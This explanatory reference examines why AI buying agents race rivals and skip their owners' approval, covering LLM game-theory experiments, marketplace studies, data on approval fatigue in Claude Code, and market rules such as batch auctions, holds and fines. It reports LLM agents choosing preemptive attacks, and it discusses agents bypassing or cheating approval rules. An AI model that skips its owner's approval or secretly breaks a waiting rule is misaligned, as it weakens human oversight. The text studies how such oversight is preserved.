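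Brunnermeier and Morgan (2010), in *Clock Games*, studied players who learn of an opportunity at different times and decide how long to wait before acting, without knowing whether the others have learned of it yet. Their theory predicts that players wait less when they learn of the opportunity closer together, and that if moves are visible, the others move immediately after the first. Their experiments broadly confirmed both predictions. Software agents that read the same price feed receive new information at almost the same moment, so this result suggests they would wait less than people who find out one by one.

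Everyone in these experiments could act without asking permission, so the results don't show how people would treat a rival they knew had to wait for it.

### Language models in similar games

Saponara and colleagues tested eight language models on the same two centipede games: four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 4. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass, and a player who stops takes three quarters of it. The researchers switched off each model's step-by-step reasoning, described each of the six turns to it, and recorded how likely it was to answer "take" or "pass". The models did not play each other.

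The answers depended mostly on the model. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smaller Qwen model and Gemma took at nearly every turn, as the theory predicts for a selfish player. GPT-5.4 almost always took from the third turn on. GPT-5.1, released less than six months before GPT-5.4, always passed in the game with a fair ending, and in the other game was likely to take only in the second half.

A model that always takes may not understand the game. Saponara and colleagues also gave the models the comprehension test on the game's rules from the experiment with people. Two of the three models that played most like the textbook's selfish player, GPT-5.4 Nano and the smaller Qwen model, answered correctly less than 23% of the time. So did one other model, while most of the rest scored above 97%.

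Minor changes in wording had little effect. It also made little difference whether the prompt asked a model to choose as a participant or to predict what a participant would choose. Describing a person's preferences had a much larger effect. These prompts listed six earlier choices about sharing points with someone else and told the model to act accordingly. The more generous those choices were, the less likely the models were to take. The only exception was the last turn of the game with no fair ending, where passing would have left both players with nothing.

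These descriptions brought the models' choices closer to people's, by 25% on average in one game and 36% in the other. But in the game that could end with nothing, only two models matched people's behavior at least as well as a coin toss at each turn. An owner who tells a buying agent to be considerate may therefore change how readily it moves ahead of a rival, but data on how people behave are a poor guide to when the agent will act.

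In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play against each other. In each round, two agents simultaneously chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best outcome for an agent was to attack alone. The second best was for neither to attack, the third was for both to attack, and the worst was to be attacked while doing nothing. The players were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Each model played 20 games in each of four versions of the game, for a total of 320 games.

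| Version | Games that ended in an attack | Attacks that came in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents | 81% | 59 of 65 |
| Two agents, told that there are exactly ten rounds | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two agents that can send messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

The third version shows that one fact in a prompt can greatly change how agents behave. Every game had a limit of ten rounds, but the agents knew this only in the third version. Sonnet never attacked in the first version and attacked in every game in the third. The models often explained their choice by reasoning backwards from the last round, an argument that most people in the centipede experiments did not act on.

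By contrast, GPT-5 Mini's games ended in an attack 45 percentage points less often when the agents could write to each other. In one game, a GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce any attack a round ahead. Nothing enforced such promises, and some agents used the messages to announce that they were attacking.

When agents attacked, they often did so together. In the first version, 27 of the 52 attacks involved both agents, and in the version with three agents, 33 of 65 involved all three. These joint attacks are collisions like those in the grab-the-dollar game.

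An attack does not become more valuable with time, so this is not a true preemption game, and early attacks do not show that models would buy the pump parts on day 2. The prompt also ranks the outcomes but does not specify whether players get the benefit of peace once or in every round, so the models had to assume one or the other. Peace is worth much more if the benefit repeats. Some of the cooperative models wrote of an "ongoing stream" of benefits, which was not in the rules.

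Chupilkin did not test other wordings, and argues that there is no natural set of prompts to sample from. The four versions had effects in the same direction in every model, except that messages could not make Sonnet's already peaceful games more peaceful, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than the percentages. Developers have since released stronger models than any in these two studies, and results can change a lot between releases, as they did between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4.

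### Do buying agents reward the fastest seller?

A seller's agent may have to ask its owner before it quotes a price. How much this delay hurts the seller depends on whether buyers wait for slower offers, and in one large simulation they hardly waited. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built an artificial market in which some agents shopped for customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one.

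In a test of three competing offers, the agents chose the first to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 took it least often in the contractor market, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time.

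Suppose agent A sells building repairs, and its offer arrives third instead of first because it waits for its owner to approve each quote. Even with the most patient buyer in the study, its chance of winning the job falls from 60% to 13%. To be worth the delay, the owner's review would have to make each job it wins about four and a half times as profitable.

This contest is harsher than a preemption game in that sellers have less reason to wait. In the preemption game, an agent that buys the pump parts too early pays a higher price, which limits how early agents will buy. A seller that replies early loses nothing unless haste makes its quote worse, so each seller gains from being a little faster, however fast the others already are.

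The speed test may overstate the advantage of replying first. In a related test of listing order, the three businesses were identical. If the offers in the speed test were also equally good, an agent lost nothing by taking the first, and it might have waited for a better one. Another part of the study suggests that early acceptance costs customers money. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting and by 65% with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that when the results include more poor matches, a poor offer is more likely to arrive early and be accepted.

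The better models (GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) chose about equally among identical businesses, regardless of their position in the search results. The time at which an offer arrived affected these models' choices far more than the business's position did.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) confirms the point about lists with newer models. The benchmark gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels and repeated each choice with two of the options swapped. Five small models, each with about eight billion parameters or fewer, picked the first hotel shown between 88% and 100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to the hotels on offer, although some still favoured earlier or later listings. Some of these models also saw lists of five hotels and chose the first one only 2% to 10% of the time.

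In PriceBench, however, the model sees every option before it chooses. The results show that most current models can compare offers they already have. They do not show whether those models would wait for an offer that has not arrived, which is what a seller with a slow owner needs.

### Are people still checking what their agents do?

The owner in the earlier examples always reads the request and nearly always answers correctly, but users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often do neither. The agent originally asked for approval before each action by default, and users could turn these requests off. According to Anthropic figures from February 2026 reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

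Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something went wrong. That can work for a change to a program, which the user can usually undo, but it does not help the workshop's owner, who will learn of a bad compressor only after agent A has paid for it.

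Many users who still answer permission requests barely consider them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action. Most of these actions are probably safe, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

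Anthropic also had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a programming study. Partway through, the software replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also sells the product and used the study to support a change it was about to make. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans have used the automated check by default instead of asking users about each action. The company still recommends that people review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

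This loss of attention is usually called approval fatigue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, attribute it to the demands agents place on users, who must pursue a goal, follow a fast and lengthy record of the agent's actions, and judge each step as an expert would. When most requests are routine, people answer out of habit and find it hard to switch to careful thought for the one that matters. Mitchell and colleagues add that as a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and gradually becomes less able to step in, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.

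Asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a filter that decides which of 125 programming actions to send to a human reviewer. In one case, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, after which the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the filter sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of the actions.

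Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and did not measure it. Anthropic's testers did get worse as requests piled up, but they were far from perfect even at the start. The simulation is therefore better evidence that a best number of requests can exist than of what that number is.

### Is competition the reason?

Programming is a useful case because it mostly lacks rivals. No competitor can take away a user's chance to edit a file while the agent waits, so the rival rate λ is close to zero. People still skip approvals, and trust, habit and the wish to avoid interruptions are enough to explain why. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's February study, attributes the rise in automatic approval to growing trust and to users adjusting the settings to suit their preferences.

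The details fit that explanation better than they fit competitive pressure. A hurried user would have reason to skip reviewing both plans and single actions, yet users reject plans 13 times as often as single actions. Between a tester's first request and the fiftieth, the number of requests the tester had already answered increased, but no rival became faster.

Competition may still indirectly encourage firms to adopt the automated check. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted it completed about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. A firm might adopt the check because its competitors were getting more done, or because its programmers were tired of permission requests. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, gave the second reason, saying that fatigue was driving its engineers to switch off permission checks entirely. The check may not account for the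 whole 25% difference, because teams that chose it may already have differed from the others.

These figures don't separate the effect of rivals from that of convenience, but they do show how the two could work together. In the compressor example, a perfectly reliable owner takes ten minutes on average to answer, and asking is worthwhile if agent B takes more than 13.3 minutes. The testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If the owner refuses worn machines at that rate and still approves every sound one, asking is worthwhile only if agent B takes more than 78 minutes. At the 5% rate of tired testers, the threshold is almost four and a half hours.

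An inattentive owner prevents few losses, so even a slow rival gives an agent enough reason to stop asking for her approval. Convenience may first make her review nearly worthless, and competition may then give her or the agent a reason to drop it.

A version of Anderson and colleagues' experiment could measure the effect of rivals directly. Some investments would be worthless, and a player could ask a second person to check an investment before making it, which would take a few seconds. If players skipped the check only because it was a nuisance, they would skip it as often when playing alone as in groups of three. Any extra skipping in the groups would be due to competition.

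## Which rules let an agent wait without losing?

An agent loses nothing by waiting for approval if speed does not decide who gets the prize, if the reward for coming second is high enough, or if the agent can secure the opportunity before hearing from its owner. Rules can create each of these conditions, and can also make it unprofitable for rivals to act without approval. Financial markets have tried some of these rules because trading firms compete to be millionths of a second faster than one another.

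(The worked figures below are this reference's own calculations, except where the text credits them to a source.)

### Treating orders as simultaneous

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a firm is offering shares at $100 when public news raises their value to $101. If N equally fast firms react, that firm rushes to cancel its offer while the other N − 1 rush to buy at the old price. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) points out that the firm that made the offer loses this race with probability (N − 1)/N, or 90% with ten firms.

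*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) blames the design of the exchange. It proposes frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. Orders within an interval count as simultaneous, so arriving a microsecond earlier gains a firm nothing. Firms that want the $100 shares have to outbid one another instead, which pushes the price towards $101.

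The average FTSE 100 stock had 537 races a day, and races made up about 22% of trading volume, according to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). The paper uses nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including failed orders, which ordinary trading data omit. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, for a prize of about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Both figures are projections, not measured results of a reform.

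A tenth of a second would not help agent A, whose owner takes ten minutes to answer. *Libra* (2019), a paper on fair order matching, gives a formula that shows why. If an opportunity appears at a random moment in an interval of length L, a trader who is slower by d wins it with probability

½ · (L − d)/L.

If the interval is a tenth of a second, a trader ten microseconds slower than its rival has almost an even chance of winning. An agent ten minutes slower has a 42% chance if the interval is an hour, and no chance if it is ten minutes or less. A dealer can do better by starting the interval when it publishes the offer. If it then accepts orders for half an hour, an owner who takes ten minutes on average to answer will do so in time in 95% of cases.

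Longer intervals make everyone wait longer for the auction. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) stresses that this includes traders who lose a lot by waiting, such as a workshop whose only compressor has just failed. *Libra* adds that traders may still race to submit orders just before an interval closes, and may ask for more than they want to get a larger share.

### What happened when exchanges changed their rules

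The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran batch auctions every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues studied its 100 largest companies, with Korean stocks as a comparison. After the switch, firms that offered to trade lost more to faster or better-informed traders. Overall trading costs rose for the most heavily traded stocks but stayed about the same for the least traded third. Measures of how accurately prices reflected information were mixed.

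A later study of the same switch is less favorable to batching. According to Aldridge's *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), Lee and colleagues found that continuous trading made small and medium-sized companies' shares easier to trade and their prices more accurate, although individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. Both findings may be right, because speed races are most common in busy stocks, so batching helps most there, while in a quiet stock it mainly delays the next price. The switch also coincided with the start of the pandemic, and the comparison with Korea can only partly correct for that.

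The share of EU stock trading that takes place in frequent batch auctions doubled from 3.1% in 2022 to 6.2% in 2025, according to the *Call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. ESMA gives possible reasons for this growth besides traders avoiding speed races. Each of these auction systems carries out at least 40% of its trades at prices between the standard price steps, which may attract business. Some trading may also have moved to the auctions from private venues after limits on those venues took effect.

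Other exchanges have added short delays, known as speed bumps. VoxEU's *Asymmetric speed bumps* describes a version that delays new orders but not cancellations, which gives a firm time to withdraw an outdated offer. Le Moign (2024) found in *Securing Passive Liquidity* that such a delay on the German exchange Eurex made French stock options easier to trade and protected the firms that offered to trade them.

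But such delays do not end the race. In Khapko and Zoican's laboratory market, described in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, asymmetric delays reduced spending on speed by only 20%. The evidence from real exchanges is mixed, according to the same paper. One study of TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, found that a delay made trading harder, and another found no direct effect on the gap between buying and selling prices.

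An online marketplace could protect human approval with an asymmetric delay, processing orders that carry an owner's signature immediately and holding all others for half an hour. Agent A's owner, who takes ten minutes on average to respond, would usually answer before an unsigned order from agent B took effect. But agent B's owner could get around the delay by signing everything without reading it.

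### Bidding for the prize

Batching alone does not stop the race for the pump parts. If the dealer takes orders once a day, both agents still order on day 3, because each fears that the other will. The dealer could instead announce a single auction on day 10, with that day's list price as the minimum. The higher bidder would win and pay the other agent's bid. Aldridge recounts William Vickrey's 1961 result that bidders do best under this rule by offering exactly what the item is worth to them.

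As before, each workshop has an independent 80% chance that the parts fit its pumps. The parts are worth $10,000 more than the list price if they fit and $8,000 less if they do not. An agent that does not ask its owner bids up to $6,400 above the list price. An agent that asks bids up to $10,000 above the list price if the parts fit and stays out if they do not.

| Who asks an owner before day 10 | A's expected gain | B's expected gain |
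|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 |
| Only A | $2,880 | $1,280 |
| Both | $1,600 | $1,600 |

Each agent gains by asking its owner, whatever the other agent does. When only agent A asks, the payoffs are the same as in the earlier example, but its owner has until day 10 to answer instead of day 2. Agents still compete away much of the prize, but they do it by raising their bids, which gives them a reason to find out what the parts are worth.

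*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, by Trivedi, Eisenstein and other Google researchers (2026), analyzes a market of this kind for AI services. AI agents bid for each user's request. The highest bidder pays its bid, answers the request and earns a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. How quickly an agent bids does not affect whether it wins.

Agents in this auction bid less than a request is worth to them, so the best agent may lose. In equilibrium, the market still achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible value. Trivedi and colleagues prove that this minimum rises to 82% if at least two agents always value the request at half or more of the best agent's average value. In simulations, the losses were often much smaller than the worst case. An agent that needed approval for each bid could compete only if the auction stayed open long enough to get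 it, and a user who has just asked a question may not want to wait ten minutes for bidding to close.

Aldridge notes that current standards for AI agents cover tools, payment and identity but do not set a rule for who gets a scarce item. Each marketplace has to choose its own. The experiments with buying agents showed that a marketplace may in practice reward the fastest seller if it leaves the choice to those agents.

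### Paying the agent that comes second

A rule can also raise the follower's payoff. Suppose the two workshops agree that whichever buys the pump parts will pay the other a fixed sum K. If the purchase brings a gain of g, the buyer keeps g − K and the other workshop gets K. Neither wants to buy before g reaches 2K, so the preemption time T1 moves later.

| Payment to the other workshop | First purchase | Each workshop gets |
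|---|---|---|
| $0 | Day 2 | $0 |
| $1,500 | Day 4.2 | $1,500 |
| $3,200 | Day 10 | $3,200 |

If agent A has to wait for approval, its workshop still gets the same amount, because agent B buys and pays it K. But if K is more than $3,200, each workshop would rather be paid than buy, even on day 10. The contest then becomes a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to buy while the parts lose their value.

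Sharing a percentage of the profit works less well, because only an equal split removes the reason to hurry. If the buyer gives the other workshop 30%, it still keeps the larger share on every day with a profit, so the race still ends on day 2.

Tan considers sharing the whole prize in the race to build AGI, while the leader alone pays the cost of acting. One way to do this is a "windfall clause", a commitment to redistribute part of the profits from advanced AI. The share that delays action until the two sides together would gain from it is

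S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D],

where π is the probability that the action is safe, D is each side's loss if it is not, and I is the cost of acting. For the furnace on the shared power line, S* is 40%. The buyer then waits until the furnace is worth $62,500, the value at which a planner would buy it. If the loss were $1 million instead of $100,000, the share would have to be 49%.

Tan argues that setting the share above S* may be wise, because delaying AGI only postpones its benefits, while a catastrophe could be permanent. But a higher share can also create a standoff. If the follower gets 45% of the furnace's value, between about $68,200 and $125,000 each workshop would gain by buying the furnace but would gain more if the other bought it.

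Enforcement is the harder problem. A treaty can entitle the loser to a share, but if AGI gives the winning state the overwhelming power Tan expects, that state could refuse to hand it over. The workshops would face a legal obstacle instead, because many countries prohibit buyers from agreeing not to compete.

### Charging for unapproved action

A fine for buying without the owner's signature makes skipping approval less profitable. Suppose both agents find the used compressor at the same moment and both owners take ten minutes on average to reply. Buying at once is worth $400 on average, before any fine, to an agent that gets the machine. If both agents ask, each can expect $350. An agent that expects its rival to ask will therefore ask too if the fine is more than $50. An agent that expects its rival to buy at once will do the same unless the fine is above $400. A fine between those amounts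 can keep agents asking if they already expect each other to ask, but it is too small to change the behavior of agents that expect each other to buy at once.

Tan's version is a deposit that a developer must post before it deploys AGI. Only the leader risks losing the deposit, so unlike the shared loss from a disaster, it does not cancel when a side compares leading with following. If the prize is not shared, the value at which a side is willing to act becomes

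[I + (1 − π)D_private] / π,

where D_private is the amount the leader forfeits if the action proves unsafe. Tan shows that a deposit of 2D, which equals both sides' losses together, delays action until it would benefit them jointly. For the furnace this is $200,000. A smaller deposit also helps. With $50,000 at risk, the buyer waits until the furnace is worth $25,000, compared with $12,500 if there is no deposit.

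Liability stops working if a disaster destroys the courts or kills everyone who could pay. Tan therefore proposes that a developer should forfeit the deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. The deposit can then be smaller, because a guaranteed forfeit has the same effect as a larger one that applies only after an accident. Tan's formula does not reflect this. For the furnace, a guaranteed forfeit of $40,000 would replace the $200,000 deposit.

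Even so, no company or government could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, as Tan acknowledges, so liability is better suited to severe accidents that society would survive. A developer that expects to dominate its rivals might also be willing to forfeit the money, so Tan would combine liability with prize-sharing.

### Approving in advance

An owner can avoid the wait by deciding beforehand which purchases she would accept. Suppose agent A's owner writes a rule about serial numbers that covers 60% of sound compressors and 5% of worn ones. Agent A buys machines that meet the rule and asks her about the rest. Suppose she and agent B each take ten minutes on average.

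| Agent A's policy | Average value per compressor offered |
|---|---|
| Ask about every machine | $350 |
| Buy every machine without asking | $400 |
| Buy under the rule, and ask about the rest | $545 |

The rule also gives agent A less reason to skip approval. About half of the machines it does not cover are worn, so buying one of those machines without asking would lose about $9 on average. Agent A therefore has no reason to avoid asking about them, however fast agent B is. The owner also gets 43% fewer questions, which should help her pay attention to the rest.

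The drawback is that she approves a description of a purchase instead of the purchase itself. A machine may meet her rule but have a fault she would have noticed. A seller that learned the rule could also pass off worn machines as ones that meet it. The limits should therefore be tightest where a mistake would cost the most, although large purchases may be the ones rivals want most.

Advance approval lets agent A act faster but does not slow agent B. If both agents have permission to buy the pump parts from the start, they race each other to buy on day 2, just as they would if neither owner required approval. An owner who wants the gain from a later purchase needs a different kind of rule.

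### Reserving first and deciding later

A reversible hold lets an agent claim an opportunity without committing its owner to it. For example, the dealer might reserve the compressor for a day for the first agent that asks. Agent A could place the hold immediately, and its owner could then check the serial number. No rival can buy while she decides, so the rival rate λ is zero during the hold. Waiting is then worth the full $700 that an instant answer would bring.

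Holds also change what agent B does. The results below assume that both agents find the compressor at the same moment and the dealer draws lots between them.

| Rule and behavior | A's expected gain | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| No holds; A asks and B buys at once | $0 | $400 |
| No holds; both try to buy at once | $200 | $200 |
| Both request a hold, and the winner asks its owner | $350 | $350 |

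Agent B now has no reason to skip approval, since asking no longer puts the purchase at risk. The agents still compete to be first, but only to claim the machine, so nobody has to rush an irreversible decision.

If every agent places holds as soon as it can, the length of the hold determines how much of the rent survives. Suppose the dealer offers a single, non-renewable hold on the pump parts and charges the price on the day of purchase. A hold that is too short would only move the race to an earlier date. With a one-day hold, the agents would race to claim the parts on day 1, and the winner would buy on day 2 for no gain. With a five-day hold, both agents would request it on day 0, and the winner would buy on day 5 and gain $3,900. A ten-day hold would preserve the whole $6,400.

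If holds are free, an agent could reserve ten compressors and buy only one, keeping the other nine from everyone else in the meantime. A deposit that the agent loses if it does not buy would discourage this. The deposit on the compressor could be as high as $1,000 before agent A would do better to buy without asking, because its owner refuses only 30% of machines.

The seller also takes a risk. If the market price rises during a hold, the buyer can still pay the old price, much as fast traders take outdated offers on an exchange. Sellers will therefore charge more for holds, or refuse them, when prices change quickly. Holds also require somebody who can reserve the opportunity. The US patent office can do this to some extent, because a provisional application secures a filing date for 12 months while the inventor decides whether to file a full one. Nobody can do the same for the right to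 deploy AGI first.

### Making every agent wait

If the dealer refuses all orders for the pump parts before day 10 and then draws lots, both owners have time to answer. Each workshop can expect $4,800 if both agents ask their owners and $3,200 if neither does. The wait has to start when the dealer publishes the offer. If it starts when each agent places its order, the faster agent still gets its order in first. The American exchange IEX uses this second kind of delay, adding 350 microseconds to incoming orders.

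If agents had to ask for approval but there were no minimum wait, their owners would race to answer. Suppose each owner can either take ten minutes on average and always be right, or take five minutes and be right nine times in ten. Both agents find the compressor at the same time and must ask. The table shows what an owner can expect.

| Her choice | The other owner is careful | The other owner hurries |
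|---|---|---|
| Be careful | $350 | $280 |
| Hurry | $390 | $318 |

Each owner does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, although they would both gain more if both were careful. A minimum wait for both, long enough for a careful answer, removes the pressure to hurry.

Whoever enforces a common rule must be able to tell whether an agent has broken it. This is easy when one dealer receives every order, but much harder when agents can buy elsewhere. It is also easier to check that an agent waited than that its owner thought about the request. Suppose ten workshops agree to wait until day 10 and then draw lots for the $6,400. An agent that secretly bought just before then would gain about $5,760 more than its chance in the draw was worth. If cheats had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $57,600 to deter them.

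Tan proposes monitoring computing hardware and having outsiders audit AI developers. A side that can confirm that its rival is years from deploying AGI no longer has to fear preemption and can take more care. Near the end of the race, though, a side that learns from the same monitoring that its rival is about to succeed may rush to deploy an unsafe system first. Tan again proposes sharing the prize, so that losing is less of a threat.

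A single exempt agent can take the prize from everyone who obeys the rule. If nine workshops have to wait until day 10 and the tenth does not, the tenth has nobody to race, so it buys just before day 10 and gains almost $6,400. If two agents are exempt, they race each other as if there were no rule, and the parts sell on day 2.

Stock markets have a similar problem, because most batch auctions run alongside continuous markets. Aldridge reports that when ESMA reviewed European batch auctions in 2019, 99.9% of the orders in them took their prices from trading elsewhere. Exchanges have little reason to close the continuous market, because they earn more when trading volume is higher, and Indriawan and colleagues found that volume in Taiwan rose after batching ended. When the American operator Cboe won permission in 2021 to run batch auctions on one of its smaller exchanges, it planned to keep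 continuous trading there as well.
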